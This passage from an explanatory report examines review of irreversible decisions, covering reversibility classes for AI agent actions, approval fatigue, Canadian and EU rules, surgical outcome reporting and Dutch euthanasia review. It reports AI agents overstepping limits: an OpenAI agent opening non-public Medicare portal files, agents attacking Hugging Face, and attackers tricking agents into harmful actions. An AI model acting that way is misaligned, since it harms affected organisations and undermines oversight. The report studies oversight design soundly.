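Inaction can be irreversible too. A surgeon who waits for a colleague's opinion on a ruptured artery may lose the patient. In the valley example, waiting would be a mistake if the dam were needed to protect a town from this winter's floods.

The rule allows for this through *c*. Suppose that reviewing an emergency operation takes half an hour, and that the delay causes a $100,000 loss in 2% of cases. The delay then adds $2,000 on average to the cost of reviewing first, which is more than the $1,200 the review would save, so it is better to operate at once and review afterwards. People can call almost anything urgent, so the organisation should define emergencies beforehand and later review every case in which someone skipped the check.

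A review policy should also specify what happens while a decision is under review. Frances Walter's insurer could have kept paying until a reviewer had read her notes. If the denial had been right, the insurer would have lost some money. Stopping payment first put the risk on a patient who might have missed weeks of care that no later reversal could restore. Where possible, the interim arrangement should allow the decision to be either upheld or reversed without lasting harm.

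Sometimes no such arrangement exists. Keeping a kidney in sequence uses up the time in which someone else could have received it. Continuing life support preserves the choice to withdraw it later, but it may prolong suffering and occupy a bed that another patient needs. The more reversible option therefore isn't automatically better, and *c* has to include the harm it causes.

### Making an act less final

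An organisation can also change the act itself so that more of the loss can be recovered. The simplest way is to add a fixed delay, like the 72-hour wait in the fever-treatment trial.

Another option is staged execution, which means doing a small part, checking the result and then continuing. A software agent told to delete 10,000 records could delete 50 and wait for someone to confirm that they were the right ones. This only works if an error shows up at the first stage, so it wouldn't expose a self-fulfilling prediction.

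A third way is to save the prior state. Waghmare and Sufi built a system for software agents in which an operator can classify a file edit as restorable if the system confirms a saved copy before the edit begins. When the copy failed in their tests, the system treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it. A saved copy restores only what it contains, so it can't undo an email or a payment that the edit triggered.

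A cancellation window is a delay between accepting a command and carrying it out, during which someone can stop it. Some email programs, for example, hold each message for a few seconds before sending it. A window works like a cheap review with low sensitivity. If people catch 10% of errors during the window, it prevents $200 of loss per decision in the example with no recovery, and is worthwhile if it costs less than that. But it only helps if the person who would object hears about the decision before the window closes.

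### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose Reversibility Classes, a standard scale for deciding when an AI agent must stop and ask. The scale rates each action assuming that the action succeeds as requested.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its user can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
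| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No one can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act alone |

An action counts as R1 only if it meets the three conditions for exact restoration described earlier. An action that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

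Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools, which are functions an agent can call to do things like read a file or send a message. They drafted the labels with help from AI. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These figures don't measure how often agents use the tools.

The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft labels in 75 cases, were stricter in 67 and more lenient in six. He agreed with one of the 31 "restorable" labels and rated the other 30 tools as harder to undo. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen the change or who had the power to reverse it.

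The check wasn't independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. At least one proposal wrongly classed a search tool as having no effect, although the tool can write its results to a file. The match rate of about one half therefore doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that people need much more exact definitions to apply the scale consistently.

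### When undoing erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether standard ways of undoing an action work. They had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then tried three methods of recovery. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had touched the file since, so it kept the second writer's work but didn't undo the agent's edit. A third method merged the versions. It removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's when the two were in different paragraphs, but stopped without changing anything when they were on the same line.

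The same thing happened in a database when an agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table removed the row too. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so it would have passed a check that only compared those two states. In Git, which keeps successive versions of code, a command to undo the latest version removed a colleague's newer version from the current history and left the agent's in place.

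These were small tests on artificial files, chosen to expose problems, so they don't show how often undoing fails in practice. But they are a reminder that restoring one person's position may take something from another. For example, if a donated kidney went to the wrong patient, a surgeon would have to remove it from that patient to give it to the right one.

### Approval fatigue

When a system asks people to approve hundreds of harmless requests, they are likely to start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Each extra request can therefore lower the rule's *d* for all the others.

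Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often their system would interrupt people by applying it to recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model by 2026. In 1,209 runs with no attack under way, the agents would have had to stop and ask 1,904 times, or for about 22% of their actions. If each request took 30 seconds to read, that would be about 16 hours of reading. Only 119 of the 770 attack-free runs that had originally succeeded would have gone ahead without interruption.

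A simpler rule, "ask before changing anything", would have triggered 1,895 requests for review, so the five classes did not reduce the burden on reviewers. But they covered more attacks. In 29 runs, attackers tricked the agent into doing something harmful and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The five-class system would have sent all 29 of those actions to a person for review, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. It would have caught the other 11 only because it treats reading a web page as a possible data leak. A rule that sent only severe actions for review would have reduced the requests to 1,087 but covered only nine of the 29 harmful actions.

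The replay counted requests, and didn't test what people would have answered. An attack gets through anyway if a tired user clicks "approve".

A reviewer who is asked less often can therefore catch more errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 200 requests a day, two of them harmful, and that the system ranks both among the 20 riskiest. If a reviewer has to answer all 200 and catches 10% of the harmful ones, she stops one in five days. If she answers only the 20 riskiest and catches 60%, she stops six in the same period. This advantage disappears if the system puts the harmful requests among the 180 that nobody reviews. Because the risk labels are uncertain, the organisation should still check a random sample of those 180 afterwards.

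The EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), likewise advises organisations to match oversight to risk. It recommends formal and fail-safe procedures where an automated decision could seriously affect people's rights, and lighter ones elsewhere. That advice is sensible, but somebody has to decide which decisions need the stricter procedures.

### Canada's four levels

Since 2019, Canada's federal government has had rules for when a decision should be reviewed before it takes effect. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact, including how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. It applies to administrative decisions about the people a federal institution serves, whether the system makes the decision or only supports it. It would not cover a targeting system like Lavender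 or a private insurer's software.

The table combines the directive's 2023 text with the current rules on expert review, which come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Level | Typical effects | Expert review before launch | Final decision | Approval to run the system (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | The system may decide | None |
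| II | Likely reversible, short-term | At least one expert | The system may decide | None |
| III | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts and two independent reports | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). Its 2024 draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the human decision and the senior approvals at Levels III and IV, and proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at the two lower levels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, describes the human decision as a current requirement, but it cites the 2023 text. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according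 to *SCITUS* (2026), which adapts an American risk framework for use in Canada.

Expert review and approval apply to the system as a whole, before it goes into use. Only the human decision protects the person in an individual case, and as discussed earlier, someone can sign a decision the software has already made. The 2024 draft tried to strengthen this protection by requiring that people review the system's recommendations for accuracy and be able to override them, and that departments document each override. Auditors need those records to find out what happened when people disagreed with the system.

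A questionnaire determines the level, and irreversibility counts for little in the score. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and a system needs at least 76% of the points to reach Level IV. The section on impact, which includes reversibility and duration along with health, rights and other effects, is worth at most 52 points, slightly less than the 55 for the section on data. A system with all 52 points and none elsewhere would score 31%. That would put it at Level II, where the 2023 text allows software to decide without direct human involvement.

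In practice, a system that could do so much harm would probably also score points for its data, its design and the people it affects. But the method adds reversibility to other risks, so low scores for data and design can outweigh an irreversible effect. The rule for reviewing first multiplies the chance of an error by the unrecoverable loss, so data and design can lower the result only if they make errors less likely or easier to catch.

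Two other features of the scoring favour lower levels. A department that has taken enough measures to reduce risk gets a 15% deduction, which would move a system from 80% to below the Level IV threshold. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so if nobody knows whether a decision can be reversed, the questionnaire treats it as low risk. Waghmare and Sufi's system instead treats an unknown action as irreversible, which is safer for high-stakes decisions but produces more requests for approval.

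Expert reviewers are supposed to check the answers and confirm the level before a system goes into use. But Level I systems get no expert review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the review that might have corrected the mistake.

World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, but it is unclear how many reached Level IV. Departments have to publish their results on the government's open-data portal before a system goes into use, so an outsider could count the Level IV assessments.

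## What does public reporting reveal, and how does it change behaviour?

Canada's published assessments show how risky a department considered a system before launch, but not how often its decisions were wrong. The public can learn that only if someone publishes what the system did. Most of the evidence on how publication changes behaviour comes from heart surgery, where it may have saved some patients and led surgeons to turn others away.

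### Three kinds of report

A case summary gives the facts of one decision, the reasons for it and a reviewer's verdict. Dutch euthanasia committees, for example, publish some of their judgments. An outsider can check whether the reasoning meets the stated standard, but can't tell how common such cases are, because the publisher chose which ones to release.

An error rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the total number of decisions. It lets an outsider compare two systems, or two versions of one system, but it doesn't show which decisions were wrong.

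An incident report describes a single failure that somebody noticed. It proves that the failure can happen and may explain why, but it doesn't show how often it happens. Suppose company A reports 12 wrongful deletions of customers' data in a year and company B reports three. If A's software agents deleted data 1.2 million times and B's did so 30,000 times, B's reported rate is one in 10,000, ten times A's rate of one in 100,000, even though A reported more incidents.

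Even these rates are too low if some errors go unnoticed. If *n* is the number of reported incidents, *N* the number of decisions, and *v* the share of errors that somebody notices and reports, the true error rate is

*n* / (*N* × *v*)

If A reports only one error in ten, its true error rate is also one in 10,000. For self-fulfilling predictions, the share of errors reported (*v*) can be close to zero, so a hospital that wrongly withdrew life support from 20 patients might have no incidents to report. A rise in reports can mean more errors or more honest reporting.

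OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company was still using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. To turn the number of organisations into a rate, an outsider would need to know how many agent runs OpenAI had checked and how many of those could have reached someone else's system.

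### Surgeons' death rates

In 1989, New York State began collecting data on coronary bypass operations, in which surgeons route blood around blocked heart arteries. It then published death rates for hospitals and later for individual surgeons. Hannan and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in 1994 that the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, had fallen from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, a drop of 41%.

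The unadjusted death rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The adjusted rate fell further because the records showed sicker patients in 1992. Patients may really have been sicker, but hospitals also had a new reason to record every illness, since each one raised the number of deaths the state expected. Green and Wintfeld found in 1995 that the recorded share of New York bypass patients with chronic lung disease had more than doubled in two years.

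Death rates may also fall where hospital results are not published. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a programme that published these results in Cleveland. Mortality there fell by about 0.2% every six months, which was statistically indistinguishable from the decline in the rest of the state.

The most worrying evidence suggests that public reporting may make surgeons avoid high-risk patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey in which 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally high-risk patient with a torn aorta, whose outcome would not be published. Their actual decisions may have differed from their answers.

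If surgeons refuse the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on can fall while more people die overall, so a better test counts everyone with the disease. Dranove and colleagues did this in 2003 for older heart-attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania. According to the systematic review, they found statistically marginal evidence that average mortality rose after publication began.

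*Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* compared patients whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood. In states that published outcomes, fewer of these patients received a machine to help the heart, and more died in hospital, than in other states. Among those whose condition followed a heart attack, the difference in deaths was not statistically significant. States differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that publication caused the extra deaths.

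### How much does risk adjustment help?

Defenders of publication reply that a surgeon who takes sicker patients shouldn't look worse, because the published figure is adjusted for the patients' risk. Pennsylvania's report cards, for example, show whether a surgeon's death rate was lower than expected, as expected or higher than expected for the patients treated. *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* reports that a surgeon gets a score only after at least 30 bypass operations in the reporting period.

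This answers part of the objection, but only if the predictions are accurate for the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon of average skill operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 15% risk. On average, 3.8 of them will die. If the model puts the second group's risk at 10%, the predicted total is only 2.8 deaths, and the surgeon's death rate appears 36% higher than predicted. The surgeon would appear average by refusing all 20.

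The error in this example is realistic. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* warns that doctors will be anxious to avoid high-risk patients if a model underestimates their risk. It cites an analysis in which EuroSCORE II, a widely used model, performed poorly for emergency heart surgery.

Small numbers of cases are another problem. If the average death rate is 3%, a surgeon with a 6% rate still has about a one in six chance of no deaths in 30 operations, compared with 40% for an average surgeon. A clean record over 30 operations therefore does little to distinguish the two.

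A publisher can avoid condemning surgeons for bad luck by naming only those with extreme results, but then many bad results stay hidden. According to *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients*, a British report in 2003 listed heart surgeons as meeting the professional standard if their results fell within a 99.99% confidence interval around the national average. If the average death rate were 2%, a surgeon who did 300 operations would fail that standard only after about 18 deaths, three times the expected number. The Guardian later used freedom-of-information law to get the surgeons' death rates from hospitals.

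Publishing figures can change behaviour even if few patients read them. *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a study of heart surgery in England, cites evidence that patients generally don't use such data to make decisions. Any effect is therefore more likely to come through surgeons, managers and regulators who know that others can see the figures.

### When the operator chooses which cases count

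A company that runs an AI system can choose its cases more easily than a surgeon can. It can send difficult cases to people and stop counting them as AI decisions. That may be good for patients, but it lowers the system's published error rate without making the system better.

The company can also lower its reported error rate by adding easy cases. If 50 of an insurer's 1,000 refusals are wrong, its error rate for refusals is 5%. If it also counts 9,000 routine approvals that nobody would dispute, the rate falls to 0.5%. Both figures are true, but only the first is much use to a patient whose care the insurer has refused.

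A company can also choose a test that flatters its product. Raji and colleagues report that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate" for all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to a civil liberties group, the ACLU. The claim did not address the legal and ethical problems with how the company had collected its photographs. Raji and colleagues also warn that companies can use non-disclosure agreements to keep unwelcome audit results secret, and argue that audit systems need rules on publishing results.

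To prevent this, someone other than the operator should decide beforehand which cases count. For nursing-home care, the denominator could be every request to continue payment, whether software or a person handled it. This is the same remedy as counting every heart-attack patient, not just those who had surgery. The insurer would report separate rates for refusals and approvals, and would also have to publish the results of a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

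### What European law requires

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*). OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists the harms as death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

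An incident can be reportable even if the AI system causes harm only indirectly, through a decision that a person signs. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the European Commission's draft guidance covers a wrong medical analysis by an AI system that leads to harm through a doctor's later decision. Irreversibility is part of the definition of a reportable incident only for infrastructure. If a system sends a private medical file to a stranger, the disclosure can't be undone, but it is reportable only if it also causes one of the other listed harms, such as a violation of fundamental rights.

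The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the latest dates, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident:

- Two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.
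- Ten days if somebody has died.
- Fifteen days in other cases.

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. But these deadlines start only when someone becomes aware of a problem, so they have no effect on errors that nobody recognises.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident occurred, and national authorities must pass it on to the Commission. Since the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office receives the reports for some systems, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the report. The AI Office must publish its decisions that a company has broken the rules, and a public database will list high-risk systems, but neither would show how many incidents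 there were.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds few providers, if any, until the rules that classify systems as high-risk also apply. The amendments postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt from the Act's high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

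Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about recent hacking incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

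### Registers of government algorithms

People can learn from a public register that a system exists, which they need to know before they can ask whether it affected their case. In February 2024, the British government made it mandatory for central departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools that affect the public. The register held only 33 records in January 2025, according to a report that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee published that March.

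US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. It found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of those 20 inventories. Agencies have added entries since then, so these figures don't show how complete the inventories are now.

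Even a complete register wouldn't give an error rate, because it counts systems rather than decisions. The American inventories also leave out AI in defence and national security systems, so a targeting system like Lavender wouldn't appear.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending during an evaluation opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents released to Parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes, show how slowly the news travelled:

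- **18 June (19 June in Australia):** the agent opened the files.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident after reviewing old runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** the agency's staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** the agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.
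- **19 September:** the prime minister's office learned of the incident.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI said its agent had not accessed personal health records.

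The email arrived 83 days after the incident. For the first 54 days, there is no sign that OpenAI knew about the incident, and for the last 29 it knew but did not tell the agency. A 15-day deadline like the EU's would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days. Only better monitoring could have done that. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that it had alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

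Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email. Australia was therefore relying on the company to report itself. The government is now considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would support.

### What to publish, and when

The portal stayed online until 15 September. If OpenAI had published the details in August, it would have told attackers about an unfixed weakness. Security is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the affected organisation, which can't repair a fault it doesn't know about.

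The affected organisation may also want to keep the incident private. An official at the Australian agency wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". A sensible rule would require private notice at once and publication after the repair, with a final publication date that neither side can postpone alone.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle for medical decisions. Removing a patient's name from a case summary may not hide her identity if she is the only person in her town with a rare disease. An organisation can instead publish yearly rates for a whole region and let an outside auditor read the full files in confidence. The public then has to trust the auditor about individual cases, so it helps if the auditor publishes some summaries with the patients' consent.

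Publication can make the records that auditors rely on less reliable. New York's hospitals had a reason to record more illnesses once the state published their results. A nurse who expects strangers to read her notes may leave out her doubts about a decision, though those doubts could be the best evidence that it was wrong. Time-stamped logs that software produces automatically are harder to distort in this way, but the operator still decides what the software logs. An outside auditor can compare a random sample of those logs with the published cases. After a serious incident, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

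## How have the three designs worked together in assisted dying?

Dutch law requires a doctor to get a second opinion before ending a patient's life at the patient's request, and to report the case afterwards. Regional committees review every reported case and publish their results, so all three designs apply to the same irreversible act. Doctors, not AI systems, make these decisions. People who disagree about whether the practice is right can still examine how well the review works.

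### The Dutch procedure

Ending a life on request and helping with a suicide remain crimes in the Netherlands. A doctor who meets the legal criteria and reports the death will probably not face prosecution, according to *The legal relevance of a minor patient's wish to die*, but failing to report is itself an offence. The RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the regional review committees (RTE), lists six criteria. The doctor must:

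- be convinced that the request is voluntary and well considered;
- be convinced that the suffering is unbearable and has no prospect of improvement;
- have told the patient about their condition and prospects;
- have concluded with the patient that there is no reasonable alternative;
- have consulted at least one other, independent doctor, who saw the patient and gave a written opinion on the four points above;
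- have carried out the act with due medical care.

The consulted doctor nearly always comes from SCEN, a programme that trains doctors for this task. She must have no personal, financial or hierarchical tie to the first doctor. The law requires the first doctor to get her opinion, but she doesn't have to agree. The annual report describes a man in his forties who had suffered from severe depression for more than twenty years. The first SCEN doctor was not convinced that he had no reasonable treatments left. His GP then asked the treating psychiatrist for a letter and consulted a second SCEN doctor, who was also a psychiatrist. She found that the case met the criteria, and the committee had no doubts about it.

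In doing this, the GP may have been taking the objection seriously or looking for a colleague who would agree. Another psychiatrist had named two treatments the man could still try, but the second SCEN doctor concluded that they were no longer reasonable alternatives for him. Nobody can now find out whether either treatment would have helped.

After the death, the doctor notifies the municipal coroner, who sends the file to a committee of a lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor. The file mainly contains the two doctors' reports, parts of the medical record and any written request. A legally trained secretary sorts the cases first. In 2025 the secretaries judged that 95.29% raised no questions, and committee members assessed those online. The members discuss the others at a meeting, including every case that involves a psychiatric disorder, advanced dementia or a minor.

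A committee considering an adverse finding invites the doctor to an interview and shows its draft to the members of all the other committees. If the committee makes an adverse finding, the Public Prosecution Service and the health inspectorate decide whether to act. The annual report gives the year's figures, describes typical cases and summarises every adverse finding.

### Very few adverse findings

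The committees received 9,958 notifications in 2024 and made six adverse findings, according to Dutch News' *Euthanasia cases rise 10%, more psychiatric-related deaths* (2025). In 2025 they received 10,341 and made seven. Because they were also clearing a backlog that year, they issued roughly 11,250 judgments, of which about 0.06% were adverse.

The rate was already low in earlier years. The law's fourth official evaluation, *Vierde evaluatie Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding* (van der Heide, Legemaate and colleagues, 2023), counted 44 adverse findings among 42,396 cases from 2017 to 2022. None led to criminal proceedings, although prosecutors attached conditions when they dropped nine of them. The inspectorate filed one disciplinary complaint, and the doctor received a warning.

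Dutch News describes the six findings of 2024 as procedural errors, but such errors can leave a central question open, such as whether the patient's suffering was hopeless. NL Times reports that one finding concerned a woman whose mental disorder made her clean obsessively, and who found life unbearable after a broken vertebra stopped her from cleaning. Her doctor had not asked an independent psychiatrist whether her suffering was hopeless or whether other treatments existed.

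Belgium's Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia also reviews cases afterwards. In 2025 it reviewed 4,486 registrations and sent none to the public prosecutor. If it referred cases at the Dutch rate of adverse findings, it would refer about three a year on average, and by chance it would refer none in about one year out of 16. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show that Belgian doctors are more careful than Dutch doctors or that the Belgian commission is more lenient.

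New Zealand's End of Life Choice Act adds an official check before the death. A government registrar must first confirm that the doctors have followed the required steps. One rule is that the patient must raise the subject first, according to the Ministry of Health's *Registrar (Assisted Dying) Annual Report to the Minister of Health*. If the registrar finds a missing step, the doctors can still correct it or stop. But a registrar who checks documents can miss the same things as a Dutch committee, such as unrecorded pressure from a relative.

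### Does a low rate mean good compliance?

A rate of 0.06% could mean that nearly all doctors follow the rules, partly because a colleague checks first, or that the committees rarely discover when they break them.

There is some evidence of good compliance. The SCEN doctor's objection in the depression case led to further inquiries before the man died. Doctors may also be more careful because they know a committee will read the file, much as doctors in the Latin American trial performed fewer caesareans when they had to consult a colleague. One GP told van der Heide and colleagues that the procedure forces doctors to follow a protocol.

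Some doctors also report facts that count against them. In a 2025 case, a GP reported that he had ended a husband's life while a trainee gave the drugs to the wife, because the couple wanted to die at the same moment. The committee found that he had broken the rule that the responsible doctor must give the drugs personally. His openness is reassuring, but he may not have known he was reporting a violation.

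The committees depend heavily on such reports. A specialist in elderly care told van der Heide and colleagues that the review was a "paper exercise", because the committee would not know about anything he left out of his report. He considered the SCEN doctor's visit more important. For the requirements on the request, the suffering and the lack of alternatives, a committee asks only whether the doctor could reasonably have become convinced that they were met. This process standard is fair to doctors, but a doctor who missed pressure from a patient's family could still write a convincing report.

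The committees can ask questions, but they rarely do so in person. In 2025 they invited doctors to explain themselves in 23 cases, seven of which ended in an adverse finding. The committees had chosen these cases because something looked wrong, so that proportion can't be generalized to the others.

Five of the seven findings concerned how the doctor carried out the act, such as failing to check properly that the patient was still in a coma before giving the final drug. A file can reveal such mistakes because it records times and actions, but it is much harder to tell from a file whether the patient made the request freely. The low rate of findings is therefore fairly good evidence that doctors who report their cases follow the steps that a file records, but weaker evidence about what patients wanted.

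The committees also protect doctors from unfair blame better than they protect against missed errors. They always share a draft adverse finding with colleagues in other regions, but they don't do this for most approvals. A committee could test the approvals by interviewing the doctors and relatives in a random sample of cases that had raised no questions. Even if it checked 300 cases this way and found no errors, it couldn't rule out an error rate of about 1%, which is 16 times the published rate of adverse findings.

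### Would another committee agree?

The five regional committees try to judge cases consistently. They publish a code that explains how they interpret the law. *Euthanasia in Dementia*, a review of Dutch and Belgian practice, says the code is meant to harmonise their judgments. In 2025 they also discussed 25 difficult cases across regions before deciding them.

van der Heide and colleagues compared the code with judgments on dementia, mental disorders and the accumulated ailments of old age, and found few differences. That shows that the committees follow their own code in these cases. It doesn't show how often two committees would reach the same verdict on the same file, which someone would have to test by giving them the file separately. The discussions across regions can't replace that test, because members who have read each other's opinions are no longer judging independently.

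### How independent is the second opinion?

The RTE noticed in 2025 that consulted doctors regularly failed to speak to the patient alone. In several cases, the doctor who intended to end the patient's life was in the room.

One of these cases led to an adverse finding. A woman in her eighties with Alzheimer's disease lived in a nursing home. Her doctor introduced the consultant to her and meant to leave afterwards, but stayed for the whole conversation out of professional interest, without speaking. He later told the committee that she had looked at him questioningly several times when the consultant asked her something. The committee could not rule out that his presence had influenced her, and concluded that the consultant's opinion was not independent.

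In another case, keeping the doctors apart weakened the check. A psychiatrist was preparing to end the life of a woman with a severe trauma disorder. The psychiatrist knew the colleague who had given the psychiatric second opinion, both privately and through work, so she had someone else request his update and never discussed the patient with him. The committee accepted that he could form his own judgment, but found that without that discussion she had not used his expertise to question her own conviction. Keeping two judges apart until each has reached a view makes their errors less correlated, but they still need to discuss the case afterwards.

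The committees can also use what they learn from past cases to change how doctors handle later ones, though this comes too late to help the earlier patients. They had seen doctors continue after the needle slipped out of the vein, when the patient's coma might be too light to prevent a feeling of suffocation. Since July 2025 they have always found against a doctor who lets 30 minutes or more pass between the coma-inducing drug and the final one, unless the doctor has started again with a new needle. The medical profession added clearer instructions to its guideline later that year.

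### The cases that nobody reports

A committee can review only the cases that doctors report. To estimate how many go unreported, van der Heide and colleagues surveyed doctors about a sample of deaths. They counted a death as euthanasia or assisted suicide if a doctor had supplied or given a drug with the explicit aim of hastening death, at the patient's explicit request. By that definition, there were about 9,275 cases in 2021. The committees received reports of 7,666, or 83% of the estimated total (95% confidence interval 72% to 94%).

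Few doctors seem to have been hiding something. Of the 22 doctors in the survey who had not reported such a death, 20 said they did not regard what they had done as ending a life, and one said the case had not met the criteria. Most of the unreported cases involved painkillers or sedatives instead of the usual euthanasia drugs. When doctors used the usual drugs, they reported 99% of cases.

The unreported cases also tended to lack a second opinion. Doctors reported all 258 cases in which they had consulted a SCEN doctor, but only about a quarter of the nine with no formal consultation. Nine is a small sample, and some of those doctors may have consulted someone informally. But consultation and reporting can't make up for each other's absence if both tend to be missing from the same cases.

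The committees also don't review refusals, even though a patient whose request is wrongly refused may go on suffering. The RTE says that refusals may be more common than approvals. In the 2021 survey, doctors had granted 67% of the explicit requests made by people who died, and the most common reason for not granting the others was that the patient died before the decision. That survey left out people who were refused and were still alive.

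### When the patient can no longer ask

A patient can state her wishes years before a doctor acts on them. Dutch law lets a written request (an advance directive) replace a spoken one if the patient wrote it while she was still able to decide. The directive must ask for euthanasia for a time when she can no longer express her will. If she wants euthanasia even without unbearable physical suffering, the directive must also say that she would consider her expected condition unbearable. Once she reaches that condition, the doctor must still establish, for example from her consistent behaviour, that she is suffering unbearably.

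In the case that tested these rules, a doctor ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia on the basis of her directive. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* explains why the review committee found against the doctor. The directive was unclear about whether the woman wanted to die when she entered a nursing home or at an earlier moment that she would choose herself. The doctor had also secretly put a sedative in the woman's coffee, and the committee thought her later movements might have been resistance.

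Prosecutors took the doctor to court, and she was cleared in 2019. On 21 April 2020, the Supreme Court ruled twice on how to apply the criteria to written requests. The committees then revised their code, according to a paper from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Van der Heide and colleagues write that the committees now give doctors more room to interpret a directive, for instance by asking relatives what the patient meant.

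The committee and the court therefore reached different conclusions about the same act. Their disagreement was partly about the standard, so a more complete file might not have settled it. An auditor who compares adverse findings from before and after 2020 also has to allow for the change in the rules.

Such cases remain rare. In 2025 the Dutch committees judged 11 cases in which a patient with advanced dementia could no longer decide, and published all 11 judgments. In one case, the doctor visited the patient six times in two months, read the nurses' reports and looked for any sign that she no longer wanted to die. In Belgium, doctors relied on an advance declaration in six cases in 2025, down from 19 in 2023.

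### Can someone else infer what a patient wants?

If a directive is missing or unclear, someone else, such as a relative, has to guess what the patient wanted. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people speaking for a patient misrepresented the patient's wishes about a third of the time.

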